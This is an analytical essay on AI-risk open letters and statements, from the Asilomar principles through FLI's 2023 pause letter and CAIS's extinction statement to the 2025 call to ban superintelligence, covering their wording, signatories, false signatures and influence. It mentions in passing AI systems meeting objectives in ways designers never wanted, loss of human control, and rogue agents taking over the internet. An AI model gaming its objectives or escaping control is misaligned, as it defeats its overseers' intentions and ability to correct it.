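California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution. In June 2023 a member of its lower house introduced a second resolution, which would have supported them as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the second resolution as enacted. The record attached to the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) is more detailed and probably correct. It ends with a referral to a judiciary committee in August 2023 and marks the measure as dead. A California State Assembly committee's analysis mentioned the support of "almost 4,000 leaders in government, industry, and academia". That number closely matches FLI's 3,923 "others", a category open to anyone who filled in the form.

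Nobody enforces the principles, and Gizmodo pointed out that developers could violate them without consequences. Lin replied that norms can work without legal penalties. The United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but, he said, abided by it anyway for fear of condemnation. This is harder with AI, because outsiders can recognise a landmine but have no comparable way to tell whether a company has cut corners or whether its control measures are "strict".

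In its 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI quoted the importance principle, wrote that this level of planning "is not happening", and described the labs as caught in an "out-of-control race". Later that year Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. The race avoidance principle recommends this kind of cooperation, but in 2026 the companies were still competing to release stronger models. The closest match to the self-improvement principle is a set of company policies with thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies made several public statements about such AI in 2026. Each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

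## The March 2023 call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. FLI's next open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March, and the press began covering it on 29 March. In 2015 and 2017, FLI had asked AI developers in general terms for research and good conduct. This time it asked a few companies to stop one specific activity for at least six months.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories had no part in the drafting and first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. People asked to sign had to accept or reject the text of roughly 600 words as a whole, whereas participants at Asilomar could vote against one principle and keep the rest.

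### What the letter asks for

The drafters began by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. They cited twelve works in support, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a study of how language models might affect jobs, and a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Some of the researchers they cited objected. The drafters' evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks came from OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Both companies stood to benefit if GPT-4 looked powerful, though their reports may still have been right. FLI had little independent evidence to use so soon after GPT-4's release.

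The drafters then asked whether people should let machines fill their sources of information with lies and propaganda, and whether to automate every job, including the ones people enjoy. They also asked whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

The letter comes closest to mentioning extinction in the phrase "replace us". The word "extinction" does not appear, and "existential risk" occurs only in the titles of works cited in the footnotes. Readers who already fear that AI will kill everyone will find that fear in "replace us", but others can read it as a warning about people losing their influence or their work. Propaganda and job losses were plausible effects of the systems of 2023, so a person could also sign out of concern about those alone.

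The letter left the questions unanswered but said that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide such matters. It put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to expect that the systems will do good and that their risks are "manageable". It also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might be important "at some point" for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models, and replied, "That point is now". However, FLI was asking for that growth to stop, whereas OpenAI had written about limiting its rate.

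The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, labs could keep selling and refining their existing models.

On the day the letter was released, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, FLI suggested pausing every training run whose total computation exceeded some threshold. This measure is sensible because a company can calculate the computation before training but can only test a model's abilities afterwards. But OpenAI had not disclosed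 the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known exactly what the threshold was.

The threshold would also have affected companies unevenly. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up, while OpenAI could not have trained a more powerful model. FLI responded to a similar worry, that other countries would catch up, by saying that six months was too short for that, but the letter set six months as the minimum and gave no maximum.

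During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claimed "ample legal precedent" for this standard and cited the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The letter's standard is stricter, because its wording comes from criminal law and demands near certainty, while the OECD's permits reasonable risks. The letter also described the newest models as systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", so its standard, taken literally, could have extended the six-month pause indefinitely.

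The letter closes with seven measures for governments:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

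None of these depends on a pause, and most would be useful against harms far short of extinction.

The drafters cited human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as evidence that society can halt a technology. FLI later added the scientists who stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules for them at a 1975 conference, also at Asilomar. That is the closest parallel because the researchers stopped voluntarily, but they were mostly academics and did not have competing products on the market.

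### Who signed, and how many

Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, those who signed before the release included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* from 5 May 2023 lists a sample of about 110 "most prominent" signatories. Bart Selman is third on the list, although in 2015 he had told a reporter that he and his colleagues were not very worried about superintelligence. Three people in the sample worked at DeepMind, including Krakovna, and seven were FLI's own founders or staff. Many others were professors in subjects such as chemical engineering, molecular evolution and theoretical physics. Nobody from OpenAI had signed by 30 March, according to Fortune (2023). Altman, LeCun, Andrew Ng and Yudkowsky all declined, for very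 different reasons.

According to Coulter's report, the published count of signatures rose from more than 1,100 on 29 March to more than 1,800 two days later. It reached 27,565 on 5 May, passed 30,000 by September, and stood at 31,810 in 2026. About 87% of the names now on the list were therefore added within about six weeks of the letter's date, and only 4,245 have been added since. The total reflects how much attention the letter got in the spring of 2023 and is weak evidence of how opinion has changed since.

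Several other figures do not fit this series. FLI's FAQ, also dated 31 March, mentions over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which would make at least 3,000 people even with some overlap. FLI kept updating that page, so the numbers may be from a later date. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported more than 30,000 signatories in the first days. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories, put the total at over 50,000 within two months, nearly twice FLI's own count in early May. These larger figures may include submissions that FLI had received but not yet checked, in which case it never published a large share of them.

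### The false signatures

FLI sent the letter to reporters under embargo before its official release. During the embargo, Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list of signatories. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell found Altman's name especially surprising because Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop training GPT-4's successor. When Gorrell asked about the two names, Aguirre replied that both signatures "were fake" and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting.

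After the embargo lifted, Altman's name appeared again, and then the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. Vice reported further false entries for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and for LeCun. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on a Guardian report.

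In response, FLI stopped publishing new names. In a notice on the page, it said it was still collecting signatures but needed time for its vetting to catch up. It gave "high demand" as the reason and did not mention the false entries. It also said it had directly verified the signatures near the top.

In a fuller explanation, FLI said that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that people had "maliciously" added others to the list before FLI was ready. This explains why Altman's and Gates's names first appeared, but not why Ja Rule's appeared or Altman's returned, since both happened after the release and after Aguirre's assurance about tighter vetting. More likely, the form put names on the page as soon as someone typed them in, and staff deleted the false ones when they noticed them. FLI now reviews every signature it publishes.

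Five known false names made no real difference to a total of more than a thousand, but they did more damage to the list's other purpose of showing people who shared their concern. The forgers had picked famous people, whose names readers would notice first. Anyone who saw LeCun's name would have concluded that one of the field's best-known sceptics had changed his mind. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that the list was almost impossible to vet and that they "didn't trust any of it". For a day or so, readers had to rely on other confirmation. A Reuters reporter established that Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and Harari.

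### Why people signed

Some of the genuine signatories immediately qualified their support. Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right".

Even the two researchers whom FLI had consulted on the text presented it mainly as a way of giving governments time. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that laws and regulations take years to put in place, so it was important to raise awareness quickly and encourage public debate. At a press conference he talked about the concentration of power and the threat to democracy. In the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, Russell complained that people had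 misunderstood the letter. He said it did not ban AI research, and that the technology had got ahead of the rules for it. Tegmark came closer to FLI's usual concerns when he told reporters that, in the worst case, humans would gradually lose control of civilisation.

Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their study for a course at MIT, wanted to know what the less famous signatories thought. They emailed the first hundred people on the list whose addresses were public. To raise the response rate, they also wrote to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, since an email from an MIT address was more likely to reach those people. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered a long or a short questionnaire to people who had no time to talk. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails, a response rate of 26%, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. These people lived on five continents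 and included retired professors, active researchers, lawyers and company heads.

Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, did not believe any signatory expected one. Many still agreed with the demand. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Quite a few doubted that six months was realistic or that a pause was the right step.

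Some disagreed with far more than that. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University, who is on FLI's list of prominent signatories, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so he weighed it up and found that "on average" it matched what he believed.

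They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Several interviewees did not blame the developers and thought competition trapped them, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and none trusts the others to slow down too. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance to build AGI would let a group of researchers stop them. He was more interested in reaching regulators, as was the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even though the moratorium failed.

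According to the paper, a large majority of the interviewees did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. The clearest exception was James Koppel, who writes about software quality. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. He did not think systems beyond GPT-4 were safe to develop at all, so he wanted much more than a six-month pause. Rosman was somewhere in between. He feared that malicious users might produce toxic agents that kill large numbers of people, and that there might be "only one shot" at getting something right.

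Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Other common worries were misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, weapons, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries. Very few interviewees brought up the environment.

Many of these concerns have the same technical cause as extinction risk. Nobody could explain why the newest models produced the outputs they did, and it was hard to specify what one wanted from them. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described how a system can meet its stated objective in a way its designer never wanted, a problem the 2015 research document had illustrated with a vacuum cleaner. He compared releasing such systems to building a new type of bridge and letting the public try it out. Arguments for extinction risk combine this difficulty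 with the assumption that systems will become far more capable.

Respondents could doubt that doomsday was near and still consider strict regulation. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the dangers already present, but he was also one of three respondents who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Perilli had signed the same demand for a halt but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. All the respondents agreed that AI was developing too fast and that the free market alone could not be trusted with it.

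Struckman and Kupiec admitted an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Nearly three-quarters of the people they wrote to (106) did not reply, which may have skewed the results in either direction. People with public email addresses are disproportionately academics, and the extra messages to MIT made the sample even less typical. The pair reported their main findings in phrases such as "almost none" and "a large majority". They did not ask directly about extinction, so it came up only if respondents mentioned it when asked what made them nervous.

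The timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, about a month after the letter came out. By then no pause had followed and critics had attacked the proposal for weeks, so signatories may have remembered expecting less than they actually had.

The study still shows that signing the pause letter did not necessarily mean predicting extinction. If "a large majority" of 37 means at least 19 people, then at least 13% of the 143 signatories contacted did not expect an apocalypse, whatever those who did not respond believed. The true share could be far higher, and the study does not establish how many of the 31,810 signatories fear extinction.

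### What happened afterwards

No company paused. In September 2023 Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed held the same view of the letter's prospects. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared. Anthropic, which told Kahn on the day the letter was released that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" ways of making AI safer, also kept building models.

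The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defends the letter by arguing that it changed the debate. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), FLI took credit for having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. By the first anniversary, Aguirre could add President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. FLI called it a year of "unprecedented momentum".

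All of this happened after the letter, but the letter may not have caused it. ChatGPT had been spreading since November 2022 and GPT-4 had just come out, so politicians would probably have held hearings on AI in 2023 anyway. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the letter can at most have influenced its final form.

Some of FLI's early examples are more closely tied to the letter. According to FLI, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, used the letter to urge governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI faster. If so, this was a direct effect, although UNESCO was promoting principles it already had. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, and FLI cited this complaint as part of a momentum that went "far beyond FLI's efforts". The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter,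 so the complaint is poor evidence that the letter had persuaded anyone new.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Russell had often compared humanity's response to AI to an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens, and he said that after the letter people had returned to the office and read the email. Jaan Tallinn called the public reaction "mindblowing". Marcus was much less impressed because he saw a lot of talk and many photo opportunities, but no new laws and no commitment from any major company to be open about its training data.

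Six months is a short time to pass legislation, and some of what Marcus found lacking came later. Biden's order required developers to share safety test results with the government, which resembles the oversight of highly capable systems that FLI had asked for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Aguirre conceded in 2024 that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" and that companies had little or no legal liability for misuse. FLI's claim is strongest on attention, which is what most of the interviewed signatories said they wanted. It is weaker on laws, and FLI could claim no effect on companies' behaviour. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* similarly concluded that the letter started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace.

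The idea of slowing down returned in 2026. Workers at leading AI companies called for it in July, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) summarised its three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian ones. The 2023 letter had also included outside scrutiny and shared standards, but FLI had wanted a complete stop above a threshold, while Amodei proposed a slower pace.

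Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter, unlike Altman and Hassabis. There were more immediate reasons than FLI's letter for Altman and Hassabis to change their position. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Data centres had become unpopular, elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz thought a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

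Amodei also wrote that companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or the Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. In 2023 FLI had argued that nobody "wins" by being first to build a system that may be uncontrollable. The 2026 proposal shared a gap with the letter, since the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

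## The May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, CAIS released a 22-word statement that did not ask anyone to stop anything. Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed it, though they had declined to sign the pause letter. Altman's company had built GPT-4, and Yudkowsky believed that much more powerful systems built in a similar way would kill everyone.

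### The wording

The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, by any amount and by any method. The phrase "the risk" implies that some risk exists, but it could refer to a chance of one in ten thousand or nine in ten.

None of FLI's three earlier texts had used the word "extinction". CAIS chose this blunter word but asked for much less than the pause letter did. The phrase "a global priority" leaves open how many other priorities there are, and the sentence doesn't specify who should act or what they should spend.

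The second half of the statement puts this priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It compares how much attention the dangers deserve, not how likely they are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people and a 1.25% chance that AI kills all eight billion. The expected toll is 100 million deaths in both cases, so this person could give the two equal priority while thinking nuclear war eight times as likely.

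The comparison also makes the meaning of "extinction" less clear, because most pandemics and most imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors. A reader who starts from these examples may conclude that the statement is about very large disasters in general.

### What a signatory can believe

The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Signatories may expect the danger in five years or in two hundred. They may fear an AI system that pursues its own aims, or a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. They may want a ban, or only more research funding.

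Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could drive humans extinct. He put the risk from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had thought the statement meant the same. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. CAIS still listed him as a signatory in October 2024.

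*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes high odds of disaster from two other signatories. Bengio estimated a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Even these are not quite estimates of extinction, since a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

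The views of two more signatories are hard to determine. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2015 but still wanted research on loss of control. He may have become more worried by 2023, but he could have signed without changing his mind. Moshe Vardi signed although he had said after the pause letter that doomsday was not at hand.

Three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was still a way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Schneier quoted this and agreed. This was the critics' opinion, but nothing in the statement contradicts it.

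### How CAIS put it together

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single sentence, which he thought could draw a broader consensus than a letter. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that CAIS wanted to unite experts who share a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or the steps to prevent them. Dan Hendrycks said that CAIS did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text, and that he hoped the statement would inspire further thought about policy (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

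Altman's signature suggests that the method worked. He had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Meyer remarked, the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that company heads liked a text that advertised the power of their products without restricting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of marketing on the day the statement was released.

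According to Roose, CAIS first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The statement then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people within AI wrongly believed there were "only a handful of doomers".

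The signatures show that more than a handful of people in AI would publicly call preventing extinction a priority. They are weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because a statement that worried people circulate among their contacts will tend to reach other worried people first. CAIS has not published how many people saw the draft and declined to sign, so nobody can calculate what share agreed to sign.

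The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) discussed remedies separately in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the week after the statement. CAIS listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as further risks. It also supported a proposal from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause. This liability could cover harms ranging from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. The signatories of the statement had not endorsed this or any other policy.

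### The signatories

Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed the statement when it was released. His description was too narrow, because the signatories included philosophers, lawyers and climate scientists as well as over 100 professors of AI.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) emphasized the prominent signatories in its press release. It noted that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists and had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It also listed people who had written standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as scientists behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and behind every version of GPT. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hardly anyone from those companies had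 signed FLI's pause letter. Musk and Steve Wozniak, whose names had led much of the coverage of that letter in March, were not on the new list.

CAIS also reached researchers in countries where the organisers of the Asilomar conference had few contacts. The signatories come from more than two dozen countries and include Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. Two others work for the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance. These signatures make it harder to dismiss the worry as Californian, though a few academics cannot speak for their governments or for most of their colleagues.

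Some signatories were experts on the dangers that the statement compares with AI. Stephen Luby of Stanford studies infectious diseases, Angela Kane had been the United Nations' high representative for disarmament, and Allison Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Alan Robock is a climate scientist at Rutgers. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. These signatories know how badly governments handle large risks, which gives them some authority on what should count as a global priority, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone.

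The list of signatories has roughly doubled since its release. The Center for AI Safety does not publish a total, but the October 2024 version has about 690 names. The center labels around 310 of them (about 45%) "AI Scientists" and around 375 "Other Notable Figures", and leaves a few unlabelled. Signatories outside the first group include the musician Grimes, an Apollo 9 astronaut, a former prime minister of Nepal and a professor of art.

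These labels are only a rough guide to expertise. Altman and Yudkowsky are listed as "Other Notable Figures", and so is Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist with a Turing Award. A director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an "AI Scientist". Some job titles are also out of date. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Mira Murati as its chief technology officer, although both had left in 2024. Counting signatures by employer from this list therefore mixes past and present jobs.

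### Who was missing

Meta was the only large AI developer whose absence CAIS mentioned in its press release. Meyer called the remark pointed. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He considers the fear of extinction misplaced. By October 2024 the list included two Meta employees, the marketing scientist and a researcher named Felix Juefei Xu, but none of the company's leaders.

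The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that Gary Marcus was also missing from the signatories at launch, although he had signed the pause letter in March and had just told the US Senate that AI needed more regulation. His case shows that some people who wanted strict rules for AI, even some who had signed the March letter, were unwilling or in no hurry to sign a statement about extinction.

### Headlines

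CAIS headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" and attributed this to top AI scientists. The scientists had agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside other risks. CAIS turned that agreement into a claim about how large the risk is, which the scientists had not signed.

Several outlets did the same. Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, is nearly the same as CAIS's. A widely reprinted news story, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, went further and said that AI could create "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war and pandemics like Covid. That wording is inaccurate, and it oddly implies a risk close to zero, since hardly anyone expects a pandemic like Covid to kill off humankind.

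The New York Times headline, that AI poses a "risk of extinction", and the BBC's, that AI could lead to extinction, were fairer. Schneier found both surprising, but the sentence he signed does presuppose such a risk. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* avoided the problem by using the first half of the sentence as its headline. Hayward (2023) was more dramatic, opening *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* with "We could all die" and explaining that he meant the whole species.

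The preamble got much less attention than the statement, although DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it was more than twice as long. The preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" before the most severe ones. A reader who saw only the statement would have missed this and could easily have concluded that the signatories cared only about extinction.

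### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI poses "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them. He had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before, so the statement was not his first warning of the risk.

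The statement did not immediately change British policy. In March the government had published a white paper that left AI regulation to the existing regulators in each sector, and Hayward contrasted this "pro-innovation" approach with the signatories' alarm.

Sunak returned to the statement five months later, just before the first global summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read out the whole sentence and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He said that losing control of AI was a risk in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He then argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. Sunak thus treated the company heads' signatures as a reason to take the risk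 seriously, while critics had found them grounds for suspicion.

In that speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models for harms ranging from bias to the most extreme risks. He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change. But he said Britain would "not rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write good laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The one-sentence statement was compatible with both this programme and the strict licensing that other signatories wanted.

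He also told his audience that "we don't have a shared understanding of the risks that we face", so he wanted the summit to agree on a first international statement about them. The most senior politician to quote the extinction statement therefore did not treat it as proof that experts agreed. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported the speech under a headline that wrongly attributed to Sunak himself a warning that the risks were equal in scale.

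In the United States the evidence of influence is weaker. When reporters asked about the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that people had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. A few months earlier she had laughed at a question about extinction. In its newsletter, CAIS pointed to this change of tone and to a new federal research plan that called for work on "existential risk" from AGI. But the statement cannot have influenced the plan much, because the newsletter came out only a week after the statement and national research plans take longer than that to draft.

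The Center for AI Safety claimed in its review of the year, *AISN #28*, that the statement had "notably raised public and government awareness" and had placed extinction risk firmly within the Overton window. Sunak's speech supports the second claim, because a head of government used the word "extinction" in a formal address. The first claim is harder to check, because GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came in the three months before the statement and also raised awareness.

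### Later use as proof of consensus

CAIS was the first to treat the list of signatories as more than a list of names. Its press release described a "historic coalition" that was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish that people hold an opinion, but not that the opinion is right, and the statement gives no arguments for it.

By 2025, authors were citing the statement as evidence of the whole field's views. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that people should address. In the next sentence, they cited the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed in 2023 and quoted the statement in full.

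The signatories did agree that the risk deserves action, and "luminaries" is a fair word for many of them. But the statement does not mention misalignment, so someone who feared only terrorists using AI could have signed it. By CAIS's count, more than half of the signatories are not AI scientists. The list also does not establish a consensus in the field, because it includes only people who chose to sign and so does not show what share of researchers agree.

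Scher and colleagues do cite a separate source for the consensus itself. They also cite a 2023 survey in which a large minority of respondents (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that people build AI that outperforms humans at every task. Whether that amounts to a consensus depends on how small a chance still counts as a "significant threat", and they acknowledge earlier in the paper that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation".

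Those who cite the statement go furthest beyond it when they propose remedies. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. The treaty would have stopped the main work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose chief executives signed the statement.

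## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a statement whose signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must also be "strong public buy-in". The statement went further than the pause letter and concerned a technology that no company had yet built, rather than models that companies were about to train.

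### The wording

The prohibition would apply to development as well as release, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it never released it. Weaker systems would stay legal. In the press release, Hardin wrote that the signatories wanted controllable AI tools for health, energy and education, not slower AI development.

Extinction appears only in the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute labels "Context". It is the last in a list of concerns, after people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom, dignity and control, and national security risks. The sentence that people endorse gives no reason for the prohibition, so someone who fears only mass unemployment could sign it. The Daily Beast put extinction in its headline, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. A signature here is weaker evidence that someone fears extinction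 than a signature on the CAIS sentence, but stronger evidence that they want a particular technology stopped.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

FLI did not say who would decide whether scientists agree. Someone would have to settle which scientists count and how large a majority is "broad". The first question arises because many of those who know most about frontier AI work for the companies building it. The words "will be done" also require scientists to agree both that a safe method exists and that the developers would use it. In March 2026 FLI and dozens of other groups, including trade unions and Christian organisations, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the call for a prohibition. The text on the sign-up page *Say No To Reckless AI* has "can be done" instead, which requires scientists to agree only that a safe method exists.

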